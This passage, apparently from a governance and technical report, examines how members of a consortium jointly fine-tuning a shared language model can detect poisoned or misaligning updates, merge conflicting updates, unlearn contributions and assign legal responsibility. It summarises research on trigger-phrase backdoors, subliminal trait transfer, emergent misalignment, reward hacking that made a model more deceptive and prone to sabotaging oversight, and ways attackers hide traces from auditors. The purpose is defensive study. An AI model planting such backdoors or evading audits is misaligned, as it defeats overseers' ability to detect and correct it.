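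Ordinary human-written data looks less dangerous. In the same study, it caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. But B could also do damage with a badly designed reward. A model in the study that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

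Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original result on GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models with up to 671 billion weights. They trained one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, then repeated the experiment with a different seed. Only two models became misaligned both times. This is not very reassuring for a frontier consortium, because those two had 235 and 671 billion weights, and the damage tended to increase with size. When the researchers used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, although some of the test questions covered similar topics to the advice.

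A well-behaved base model does not seem to offer much protection against a harmful update. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four models with different early training, including the one that had behaved best beforehand, all became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A member's training data can be free of wrong answers and still pass on an unwanted trait. Suppose a member has a private model, derived from the shared one, that flatters its users, and uses it to write practice exercises for the shared model. A reviewer finds no flattery in the exercises, but the shared model may still start flattering users after training on them.

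Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment, in which they told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and then had it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats too, though the data never mentioned them. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also appeared in the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Cloud and colleagues did not find it between models that had started from different random weights. They argued that when teacher and student start from the same weights, learning to imitate any of the teacher's outputs also makes the student more like the teacher in other respects.

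This matters to the consortium because all its members start from the same base model, so any member's derivative could serve as a teacher model for another member's update.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a shared base is not strictly necessary for a preference to pass from teacher to student. They mostly used models with 160 million weights. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 per cent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, only 19 per cent did, typically by less than one point. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen, two unrelated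 model families. A shared base therefore remains the main risk when training on generated text. But Tang and colleagues found that a shared base did not consistently increase transfer when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, which carry more information than the text alone.

Filtering the exercises for suspicious words would not stop the transfer. Rewriting the exercises might help, since *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which paraphrasing the data or shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only in frequency, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained in their smallest models. B would do better to generate exercises with the official checkpoint, or to have another member test the teacher first.

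### Planted documents

An attacker may need only a few hundred documents to plant a hidden behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

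The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to B's situation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They got similar results with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older commercial model. If the members pool their data, they therefore cannot count on clean data from A, C and D to dilute B's planted examples.

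Without the trigger, the Llama model still refused harmful requests and did about as well as before on standard tests. A reviewer who did not know the trigger would have had little chance of finding it, since 50,000 words can form 2.5 billion two-word phrases. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a planted behaviour, but the researchers did not test whether such a behaviour would survive full safety training. They also did not test any frontier models, so the claim that a few hundred documents would be enough for one is an extrapolation.

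### Merging that resists outliers

The members can choose a merging rule that limits the effect of any one update. Suppose the four updates would change a certain weight by 1, 1.2, 0.9 and 9. The mean is 3.025, because the 9 pulls it far from the other three values. The median is 1.1, halfway between the two middle values, and would still be 1.1 if the 9 were 900.

A merging method is Byzantine-robust if it still produces an accurate model when a limited number of participants are malicious. With four members, the median can withstand one attacker but not two. If two attackers propose 9 and the other members propose 1 and 1.2, the median is 5.1.

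Another approach, norm bounding, limits the size of an update. An update that changes one weight by 3 and another by 4 has a size of 5 (the square root of 3² + 4²). If the limit is 2.5, the steward can halve both changes or reject the update. *ByzSFL* (2025) describes such limits as simple but effective against outliers and some kinds of malicious behaviour. *RoFL* (2021) also finds that they stop many attacks, but are much less effective against those that exploit a model's ability to memorise. A planted trigger can be one of these, because memorising a single rare phrase may take only a small change in the model's weights.

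### When an honest member looks like the attacker

Robust merging works best when honest members propose similar changes. Suppose D trains on a minority language that the others lack, and one weight matters mostly for that language. A, B and C propose changes of 0.1, 0 and −0.1, while D proposes 2. The mean is 0.5, but the median is 0.05, so the model learns almost nothing from D. The steward has treated D like the attacker who proposed 9, because it cannot tell them apart from the numbers alone.

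A similar problem arises when reviewers test the model's behaviour. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had an AI agent rate fine-tuned models for risk. It gave high risk scores to some harmless models, including one trained on Kashmiri. That score was partly justified, because the model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent or helpful. A consortium that rejected every such update would block fine-tuning on the languages that the base model handles worst.

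The members can review an unusual update more closely instead of rejecting it automatically. A reviewer who reads Kashmiri could check D's data and test the model in that language. D could also train twice, on separate halves of its data. If both halves produce similar changes, the language is a likely explanation for the unusual update, though an attacker could plant the same material in both. Once D's update has passed review, the members should merge it by a weighted average, since the median would discard it again.

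### Tests before the merge

Reviewing an update requires both shared and secret tests. With a shared test set, every member can check B's scores, but B can keep training until its model passes. An outside tester can hold a secret set and run it only after B has submitted the hash of its update. The tester should report only broad results and replace the questions regularly, or B will learn over several rounds what they contain. Each member could contribute some questions, so that testing in D's language does not depend on questions written by A. The tester can first try the questions on the current checkpoint, to stop a rival from slipping in ones that nobody could pass.

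The tester should ask checkpoint 40 and B's version the same questions and compare the answers. The tester may need many answers. If B's version gives a harmful answer 1 per cent of the time, there is a 37 per cent chance that a test with 100 answers will include no harmful ones. With 720 answers, the number Schreiber and Goldstein collected from each model, the chance is below 0.1 per cent.

Fine-tuning often weakens safeguards slightly even when the data is harmless, so Schreiber and Goldstein compared each model trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. B could likewise train a second copy of the model on contracts that an outsider has checked. If only the original copy misbehaves, B's data is the likely cause.

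B should also save copies during training for the tester to examine. In Schreiber and Goldstein's code experiments, models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. Misalignment appeared in seven training runs, and in five of them an earlier copy had at least 90 per cent of the skill and no measurable misalignment. B could submit that earlier copy instead. Using an earlier copy worked less well for medical advice, where misalignment appeared much sooner.

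A repaired model can pass the test and still be misaligned. One early copy, from the 235-billion-weight model, behaved about as badly as the fully trained version when the researchers used hostile prompts. Other repairs have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues suppressed misalignment in GPT-4o with about 200 good examples, but *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three mitigations made misalignment rarer without eliminating it. Certain prompts, some of them harmless, still triggered it. If B repairs a failed update, the tester should therefore use new questions and vary their context.

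Egler and colleagues measured how well an AI agent could find deliberate attacks. They made eight harmful versions of GPT models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and five harmless ones. The agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, audited each version 20 times. These are the detection rates when the researchers allowed 1 per cent of audits of harmless models to raise a false alarm.

| What the agent could use | Harmful audits detected |
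|---|---|
| Questions to the old and new models | 1.4% |
| A standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| Individual training examples | 23.1% |
| All tools, including tailored tests and a summary of the whole dataset | 56.2% |

The agent did best when it could read the data, work out the attack and then test for it. In one case, it learned a secret code from three training examples and used it to ask how to make a bomb. The original model could not decode the question, but the fine-tuned one answered in the same code. If B keeps its contracts secret from every reviewer, the other members cannot run this kind of test.

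Even at its best, the agent raised no alarm in more than four in ten audits of harmful updates, and it did worst on subliminal learning. The 1 per cent false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because it represents a single false alarm in 100 audits of harmless updates. The members could use such an agent to decide which updates people should examine further, but not as the only check before approving an update.

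### Looking inside the model

A model's activations, the lists of numbers it produces as it processes text, can reveal what it learned even when the reviewer cannot see the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the same 10,000 pieces of web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted the earlier activations from the later ones and averaged the difference over the first few words. When they translated this average into words, the words often included the subject of the training. When they added it to the model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its training data, even in response to unrelated requests.

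They tested this on 33 specially trained models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. An AI agent that received these clues identified the broad purpose of the training for 91 per cent of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 per cent, even when it could ask ten times as many questions. The agent with the clues also recognised that a model trained only on numbers had acquired a preference for cats. For B's update, a reviewer would expect traces of contracts and would investigate if they found traces of bomb-making instead.

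An attacker can hide these traces by mixing in unrelated text. When the researchers mixed the training data with an equal amount of ordinary web text, their agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. Honest members also mix in other data, to stop the model from forgetting older skills, and conventional chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces. Members can therefore infer little from a lack of traces.

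Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for changes in particular concepts. This second network breaks activations down into separate features, many of which people can interpret. One of GPT-4o's 2.1 million features, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Sometimes its activity indicated a problem before the model's answers did. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features, such as sarcasm and manipulation, in four open-weight models.

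Reviewers should also check for weakened features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that misaligned models behaved better when researchers restored features that fine-tuning had reduced. A check only for growing "toxic" features would miss such damage.

Members may be able to identify some traits from the update itself. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports doing this without the training data, by comparing a low-rank adapter with directions that represent words in the base model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes comparing several datasets to separate a hidden trait from the skill the student model was supposed to learn. It assumes that the trait appears consistently, and argues that an erratic one is less of a safety concern. That argument seems wrong for a planted trigger, because an attacker designs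 the trait to appear only rarely.

These methods have had little testing on the largest models. Minder and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion weights, and GPT-4o is no longer at the frontier. Outside researchers also have limited access to frontier models. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used GPT-4.1 because it was the largest frontier model available for fine-tuning through OpenAI's public service. A consortium holds its own weights and could run the tests at full scale, but it would have to measure how often they fail.

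### When the steward cannot see the updates

All these checks require somebody to examine B's update separately. Secure aggregation, which protects the members' private data, prevents A from doing so. It hides each update behind random numbers that cancel when A adds the updates together.

Suppose A, B, C and D propose 1, 1.2, 0.9 and 9 for one weight. Each pair among B, C and D secretly agrees on a random number, which one member adds to its proposal and the other subtracts from its own. B and C choose 40, B and D choose 25, and C and D choose 10.

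| Member | Calculation | What A receives |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1.2 + 40 + 25 | 66.2 |
| C | 0.9 − 40 + 10 | −29.1 |
| D | 9 − 25 − 10 | −26 |
| Sum | All the random numbers cancel | 11.1 |

Member A adds its own value of 1 to the other three members' total of 11.1 and divides by four to get the mean, 3.025. Because A sees only the total, it cannot tell that D proposed 9 or calculate the median. A can still test the merged model, but if the model fails, A does not know whose update to remove.

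The protection is also limited in such a small group. If A, B and C share their updates with each other, they can subtract them from the total to get D's. If D never sends its number, the 25 and 10 it shared with the others do not cancel, which leaves A with 37.1 instead of 2.1. Practical systems need a way to recover from this. *Armadillo* (2025) presents one that keeps working when a limited share of participants try to disrupt it.

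### Checking an update without revealing it

Several designs let the steward check the size of a hidden update. In *RoFL*, each participant supplies a zero-knowledge proof that its update stays within the limit. *PRECAD* (2021) uses two servers. D would split its 9 into random parts, such as 23 and −14, and send one to each server. Together the servers can check the size of D's whole update while learning only whether it passes. If they secretly share their parts, they can reconstruct the update, so A should not run both. Adding such checks to an existing system also takes care. *Armadillo* warns that some protocols claimed to be private against a malicious server have no security proof once the checks are added.

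Someone has to run the updated model to find out whether the update teaches contract terms or a hidden trigger, because a size limit cannot distinguish the two. The members could do this in a trusted execution environment, where an approved program tests each update separately, merges those that pass and releases only the test results and the merged weights. It would be simpler to use an outside inspector who competes with none of the members and can see every update. A would still receive only the merged model, but the members would know which update had failed.

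Either way, the members need to limit what the inspection reveals. The activation method can produce text resembling B's contracts, so a detailed report could give C the information B wanted to protect. The inspector could tell the other members whether the update passed and, if it failed, what type of problem it had. Only B and, in a dispute, the expert panel would see the evidence.

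## What happens when members' updates conflict?

Four honest members can each submit a well-tested update and still end up with a worse shared model. Their updates may change the same weights in opposite directions, so merging them cancels much of what each member achieved. One member's update may lower another's results, for example if training on contracts makes the model worse at insurance claims. Members may also have incompatible aims. B's lawyers may need the model to explain how fraudsters stage car accidents, while C, which insures cars, wants it to refuse.

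Testing the updates separately and together is usually enough to tell the first two conflicts apart. These invented scores are for C's test on insurance claims.

| Version | Score if the updates cancel | Score if B's training harms C's task |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 41 | 80 | 80 |
| With B's update only | 80 | 71 |
| With C's update only | 90 | 90 |
| With both | 78 | 81 |

In the middle column, B's update does no harm until A merges it with C's. In the right-hand column, the same update lowers the score by itself, so a different merge rule is unlikely to help much. No score can settle the dispute over staged accidents, because B would mark a refusal as wrong and C would mark it as right.

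### How a merge rule picks a winner

Suppose B and C propose these changes to three weights.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B proposes | +4 | +1 | −2 |
| C proposes | −3 | +2 | −2 |
| Average | +0.5 | +1.5 | −2 |
| TIES-merging | +4 | +1.5 | −2 |

Averaging leaves almost nothing of either member's change to the first weight. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) proposed a rule that avoids this. The rule first trims each update to its largest changes, such as the top 20 per cent. For each weight, it then adds up the positive and negative changes separately and picks the sign with the larger total. Finally, it averages only the changes with that sign, multiplies the average by a scaling factor and adds the result to the base model. The example skips the trimming and uses a scaling factor of 1.

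On the first weight, B's 4 outweighs C's 3, so C's change is discarded. The conflict between the two members is resolved by a technical setting, possibly without either of them noticing.

The rule favours large changes, which are not necessarily the important ones. If C trained for longer and proposed −5 instead of −3, the merged model would get −5 and B would lose. Members therefore have a reason to exaggerate their updates. One defence is to shrink every update to the overall size of the smallest before merging, as Lee, Eo and colleagues did in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026). The members should approve the merge rule, its trimming level and its scaling factor, and A should need a vote to change any of them between rounds.

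### How often do merges fail?

Lee and colleagues tried 22 merges, mostly of models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Seven were destructive, meaning that the merged model did substantially worse than the base model its parts came from. In one case, they averaged the weights of a mathematics model and a programming model from the same family. Each had scored above 80 per cent on a test of school mathematics, but the merged model scored 22 per cent. Merging the same two models with TIES-merging instead produced a model that scored 67 per cent.

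Adding the members' updates together can work better than TIES-merging. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) compared six methods of merging publicly available fine-tuned versions of four base models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The versions' purposes overlapped or conflicted, as those of a consortium's updates might. Only addition, the oldest and simplest method, reliably beat the base model, and usually by less than 1 per cent. TIES-merging stayed close to the base model's score. The members should therefore test more than one method on their own updates.

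The steward can also check for conflicts before merging. Lee and colleagues measure how much strength the updates would lose if they were averaged. On the first weight in the example, the mean of the squared changes is (16 + 9) ÷ 2 = 12.5, but the square of the average change is 0.25, so averaging removes 12.25. It removes 0.25 on the second weight and nothing on the third. The amount removed equals the variance of the changes, a standard measure of how much they differ.

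They calculate a risk score from this variance in about two minutes on an ordinary processor for a model with 7 billion weights. Scores were high for five of the seven destructive merges and none of the 15 harmless ones. The researchers then correctly predicted the results of 12 out of 14 further merges. A simpler measure, how often the updates had opposite signs, pointed towards the wrong merges.

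The risk grew as the separate models trained for longer. With a fixed learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, the score rose roughly with the square root of the amount of training text, so four times as much text would about double it. A higher learning rate made two models better in their own fields but made averaging them destructive. This gives members another reason to merge often, in addition to the loss of quality that Tapestry found when merging was less frequent.

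Lee and colleagues also propose a repair that averages the updates, then removes or shrinks changes on which the updates conflict too much. It brought the merged model back to 81 per cent on school mathematics. On a harder mathematics test, however, the model scored 30 per cent, compared with 54 for the original mathematics model, so a repair that prevents a collapse can still lose much of what a member contributed.

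None of these experiments involved a frontier model. Hitit and colleagues cite a study of merging with up to 64 billion weights, and Lee and colleagues cite the AI company Cohere as a developer that merges models for commercial use. Large merges are evidently possible, but the results from small models do not show how often a frontier consortium's merges would fail.

### When one member's gain is another's loss

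Training on a narrow subject can damage unrelated skills even without a merge. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on mathematics alone. Its mathematics score rose from 24 to 34, but its general conversation score fell from 49 to 16. When they mixed in general training examples, the conversation score recovered to 41 and the mathematics score reached 42. B could likewise add general examples to its contract training data, along with some insurance questions that C is willing to share.

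An average score can hide this kind of damage. If a model answered 70 of 100 questions correctly before an update and 72 after it, it may have learned two answers and lost none, or learned 12 and lost 10. The lost answers may be the ones C's customers need. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares answers question by question. It also corrects for guessing, since a model that guesses at random between two options will appear to forget a quarter of the questions on a second attempt.

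In one study of almost 30 combinations of model and training, forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and less than many earlier studies reported. The largest model had 32 billion weights. Larger models tended to forget less, which is mildly encouraging for a frontier consortium. But training models to follow instructions caused more forgetting of culture and general knowledge than of other subjects, while mathematics improved. An update that helps A's engineers could therefore erode the cultural knowledge that D joined to provide. Merging did not reliably prevent forgetting.

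Published tests may also miss the skills a particular member cares about. *CapTrack* (2026), a framework for measuring forgetting, points out that most earlier studies covered only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in real use. The members could agree how many correct answers an update may lose on the test questions each member contributes. The tester should first run the unchanged model twice to see how many answers differ by chance.

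### Why subtraction does not undo an update

Members may discover a conflict long after the merge. They can then subtract the update that caused it, which Hitit and colleagues call "forgetting by negation". This can weaken a skill, but it cannot undo the update once other members have trained on top of it.

An example with a single weight shows the error. The weight starts at 0, and B's update raises it to 4. C then trains on data for which the best value is 10, and its training moves the weight halfway there, to 7. If A now subtracts B's 4, the weight is 3. Without B's update, C's training would have moved the weight halfway from 0 to 10, so it would be 5.

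To remove B's update cleanly, the members have to go back to the last checkpoint before it. If the update entered in round 4 of 10, they return to the checkpoint from round 3 and rerun rounds 4 to 10 without it. If A kept the other members' round 4 updates, it only has to merge them again, because they all started from the round 3 checkpoint. From round 5 onwards, everyone has to train again. If B used the same faulty data in later rounds, it must leave that data out of the reruns too.

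Members can easily overlook other traces of B's influence. If C used the round 6 checkpoint to write practice exercises, those may carry it too, so C should generate them again. Members also have to rebuild any derivatives based on rounds 4 to 10.

Storing the checkpoints is comparatively cheap. Ten checkpoints of a model with 70 billion weights, at about 130 gigabytes each, take up about 1.3 terabytes. But a rerun also requires the old data, the training code and computing time from several members. A member that has left the consortium or deleted its data cannot repeat its part, so the others would have to rerun the rounds without it.

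### Unlearning without a full rerun

Approximate unlearning is meant to remove the influence of some training data with less computation than retraining. One method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the unwanted answers less likely. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never been trained on the data.

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how the order of training affects methods for making a model forget training data. The researchers trained copies of Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on the same four datasets in different orders. They then tried to make each copy forget the dataset that had taught it to refuse unsafe requests.

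The results varied greatly with the order of training. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent reduced the log-probability of the refusals about five times as much when the refusal data had come first as when it had come last. The change in mathematics accuracy after unlearning varied by more than 20 per cent across training orders. Some copies also shifted towards paraphrases of the unwanted answers, so testing only for the original wording could have overstated how much they had forgotten.

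The researchers explain the effect with a simpler, linear model. Gradient ascent pushes a model harder the further it is from the answers it is meant to forget, so small differences grow. If two models start 0.1 apart and every step multiplies the gap by 1.1, they are almost 12 apart after 50 steps, and cannot both match the model that never saw the data. A consortium that removed one update this way could not assume that the same settings would work for an update added at a different time.

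This result covers only methods that use nothing but the data to be forgotten. The members could also train on the data they want to keep, or prepare for removal from the start. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) does both. It limits what a model learns from individual examples during the original training, then fine-tunes on the remaining data when someone requests a removal. Even with this preparation, the method reportedly takes a little over half as much computation as retraining from scratch.

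The members should choose the rerun if B had no right to use its data or if the update planted a hidden behaviour. Approximate unlearning may be good enough for a bad habit, such as an overly formal tone, because the members can test whether the habit is gone and do not need to prove that every trace of B's data has been removed.

### Contributions that members can withdraw

The members can avoid much of this trouble by training separate modules instead of blending their updates. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed such modules in *FlexOlmo* so that a data owner could later withdraw its module.

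Each owner copies the feed-forward layers of a shared public model and trains that copy, called a module, while the original model stays unchanged. Because every module is trained to work with the same original, the modules can also work with one another. Each owner also trains a short list of numbers that represents its kind of data. The steward collects these lists in the router, which compares them with incoming text to choose which modules to use.

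The researchers tested the design with seven datasets, including news, mathematics and Reddit posts. A single laboratory held all of them and simulated the separate owners. The full model had 37 billion weights and used 20 billion at a time. It averaged 52.4 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. That is a gain of about 24 per cent, although the paper's summary gives 41 per cent. In a smaller test with four datasets, the modular model scored 47.8. A model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much.

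The modules also reduced the conflict between skills. A separate model trained further on mathematics improved from 8 to 53 in that subject, but its score for writing news fell from 76 to 43. The combined model scored 49 in mathematics and 81 in news writing. It could use the mathematics module for equations without making its news writing worse.

To withdraw a contribution, the steward deletes the owner's module and removes that module's list of numbers from the router. When the researchers removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. No weights trained on the news data remain in the model, so nobody has to rerun anything. However, copies that other members made before the withdrawal still contain the module.

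This separation is harder to keep in fine-tuning. Morrison and colleagues found that a module for using software tools learned almost nothing when they froze all the shared layers, scoring 20, compared with 46 when some of them could change. They therefore let each module's training alter some shared layers and averaged those layers at the end. Deleting B's module from such a model would leave B's influence in the averaged layers. But if A has kept every member's version of those layers, it can average them again without B's and retrain the small router.

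The modular approach scored 49.1 overall, close to the 50.5 from retraining the model on all the data. Averaging whole models scored 36.9, and only 6.5 when some of the models had first trained extensively on text from their own fields. Replacing the programming module with a better one raised the programming score by 16.5 points and left the other scores almost unchanged.

Withdrawal can still hurt the remaining members. Morrison and colleagues' model scored 75 on safety tests before they added a safety module and 94 afterwards. If B had supplied that module and then left, everyone's model would have become less safe. The members should train refusals and other shared safeguards into the part that nobody can withdraw, or keep a replacement ready.

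### Tracing behaviour to a member

To settle a dispute, members need to know whose update caused the problem. The obvious test is to leave out each update in turn. For example, a tester could ask four versions of the model the same 1,000 questions.

| Updates merged | Harmful answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| B's only | 30 |
| C's only | 10 |
| Both | 90 |

Removing B's update prevents 80 harmful answers, and removing C's prevents 60. These add up to 140, but the two updates together added only 80, because removing either one also removes their joint effect, which is then counted twice. Removing one update at a time can also miss a problem altogether. If either update alone were enough to cause all 90 harmful answers, removing just one would change nothing, and neither member would appear responsible.

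The Shapley value divides the total without counting anything twice. Each member's value is the average of what it adds across every order in which the members could join. If B joins first, it adds 20 harmful answers and C then adds 60. If C joins first, it adds none and B then adds 80. B's value is (20 + 80) ÷ 2 = 50 and C's is (60 + 0) ÷ 2 = 30, which add up to the total of 80.

These numbers measure how much each update contributed to the effect, but they don't measure fault. C's update was harmless by itself, and C may have followed every rule, while B may have used unapproved data. The members could use Shapley values to share credit for an improvement, but they should look at each member's conduct before holding anyone responsible for harm.

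This method quickly becomes a lot of work. Each member can be in or out, so the number of combinations doubles with every added member, from 16 with four members to 1,024 with ten. If the members trained separately and merged once, the steward can build each combination by merging the saved updates again, and most of the work is testing. If they trained over many rounds, each combination requires its own rerun. The members can instead estimate the values from a random sample of the orders in which members could be added, but they then have to allow for sampling error. Results also vary between reruns with different seeds, and this variation could easily hide a small contribution.

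Influence estimates suggest which training example led to a harmful answer, without retraining the model. A program calculates how training on an example would change the weights and which change would make the harmful answer more likely. It multiplies the two changes for each weight and adds the results. If an example from B changes two weights by (+2, −1), and the answer becomes more likely in the direction (+1, 0), B's example scores 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 2. An example from C that changes the weights by (−1, +3) scores −1, so B's example looks like the more probable cause.

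Influence estimates work best for small changes close to the current weights. They are less dependable for a member's entire contribution over ten rounds, because later training built on earlier training. Yu and colleagues' experiments give reason for caution, since models trained on the same data in different orders reacted differently to the same adjustment. With billions of weights, the program also has to approximate the full calculation. None of the merging and unlearning studies described here checked influence estimates against fully retraining a frontier model. Members can use the estimates to find suspicious examples, but should confirm important findings by training without those examples.

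### A procedure for disputes

Suppose C reports that checkpoint 45 now misses exclusions in insurance policies and blames B's latest update. A dispute could go through five stages.

1. **Freeze.** A stops merging new updates and suspends the deletion of logs, data and checkpoints. C has to submit a failing test that others can repeat, or a member could freeze the model just to delay a rival. Members may continue training on their own machines, at the risk of having to repeat the work.
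2. **Evidence.** The tester compares the model with B's update, with C's, with both and with neither. The audit trail supplies the merge settings and the results that members saw when they voted. B and C each get a week to respond.
3. **Interim rollback.** If the fault is hurting users, A restores the last checkpoint without it. This can happen on the first day, before anyone has found the cause, and does not count as a finding against B.
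4. **Finding.** The expert panel decides whether the updates cancelled each other or B's training damaged C's task, and whether anyone broke the approved terms. If the members disagree about what the model should do, they vote on that themselves.
5. **Remedy.** The members correct the cause, repeat the tests and record the outcome.

An interim rollback needs some preparation. OpenAI needed a day to roll back GPT-4o without introducing new problems, even though it alone controlled the model. A consortium whose members each run their own service would need to coordinate the rollback, and should rehearse it.

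The rollback also takes B's improvement away from its customers, so C might be happy to let the dispute continue. A deadline of 30 days, after which the members vote on the available evidence, would limit how long C could benefit from the delay.

The remedy should match the conflict. If the updates cancelled each other, A can try another merge rule, or B and C can train separate modules. If B's training made the model worse at C's task, B can retrain with examples that preserve that ability. If B used data it had no right to use, the members need to rerun the training without that data, even if the model performs well. They should agree in advance that a member who broke the approved terms pays for any rerun, and that everyone shares the cost if nobody did. Damages owed to customers are a separate legal question.

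### One merged model or a common base?

Better merging cannot resolve the dispute over staged accidents. If A averages an update that teaches the model to answer with one that teaches it to refuse, whether the merged model answers may depend on small differences in how a request is worded, which suits neither B nor C. The members could vote for one rule, but the outvoted member would then have a model that its customers do not want.

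Even a company with full control of its model has to deal with conflicting preferences. OpenAI observed in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". A consortium has to satisfy several organisations as well as their users.

Derivatives like those in Tapestry's plan offer a way to resolve the conflict because, according to AI Alliance, members could do their own safety work on them. B's derivative could then explain staged accidents to lawyers, while C's could refuse. The ten drug companies in MELLODDY divided their model similarly, sharing a trunk (the common layers) and keeping their heads (the output layers) private.

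Separate derivatives also have drawbacks. Four members would have to maintain and test five models, including the base. They would also have to adapt and retest their derivatives whenever the base changes. Morrison and colleagues' modular design has the same problem, because upgrading the original model means retraining all the modules. Members also benefit less from one another if they keep their best data for their own versions. Updates to the base can still cancel each other out or cause forgetting, which then affects every derivative.

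A single merged model makes more sense when the members want the same behaviour and serve similar users. They can test it once, fix a fault for everyone and learn from all the data. If their laws, languages or customers differ, they are better off merging only updates that help one member without hurting another, and leaving disputed behaviour to the derivatives. The forbidden uses and a minimum set of refusals would still apply to every derivative.

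The smallest members may not be able to afford a full derivative. D could instead train a small adapter and have A load it only for D's users. A would still run the service, but D could change its adapter without asking the others to change theirs.

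## Who is legally responsible for the shared model?

The consortium's members can divide costs among themselves, but their contract cannot remove their legal obligations to outsiders. Suppose the shared model recommends ten times the right dose to a patient because of an error in B's training data. The consortium agreement may require B to pay, but the patient never signed it and can claim against anyone the law holds responsible, including A. A can then ask B for the money, but may recover little if B has gone bankrupt. A regulator could likewise fine A for a missing safety assessment even if the contract assigned that job to C.

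Legislators wrote most of the relevant rules with a single developer in mind. No court or regulator is known to have applied them to a jointly fine-tuned model, frontier or otherwise. The US export order of June 2026 affected frontier models in service, but the government addressed it to one company.

### Who is the provider under the EU AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider. The provider is the person, company or other body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model or has an office in the EU. Someone else who later changes the model without acting on the provider's behalf is a downstream modifier, and may become the provider of the changed version.

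The European Commission (2025), which enforces these rules, published guidelines on how it interprets them. When several organisations develop a model for a consortium that places it on the market, "usually the coordinator of the collaborative or the consortium is the provider". The consortium itself might be the provider instead, and the Commission will assess each case separately. In the consortium of four, A is probably the provider because it holds the official copy and runs the service. If the members set up a joint company that sells access in its own name, that company would fit the definition better.

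These duties could apply even if the model is never sold to the public. The Commission also counts a model as being on the market when a company uses it for internal work that is essential to providing a service to others, as C might in handling insurance claims. D, rather than A, becomes the provider if A supplies the model to D outside the EU and clearly rules out its use in the EU, but D then builds it into a product it sells there.

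The guidelines are not legally binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, although the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package. The changes listed in *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, do not affect the definition of a model provider or the test for downstream modifiers.

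### Do several small updates add up?

A downstream modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The modifier probably qualifies as a provider if the compute it used for the modification is "greater than a third of the training compute of the ...".

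Suppose A's base model took 3×10²⁵ operations to train, which puts the threshold at 1×10²⁵. B, C and D each use 4×10²⁴ operations for an update. Each update is well below the threshold, but together they total 1.2×10²⁵, which is above it. The outcome depends on who trained for whom and who releases the result.

| Situation | Compute that counts | Likely result |
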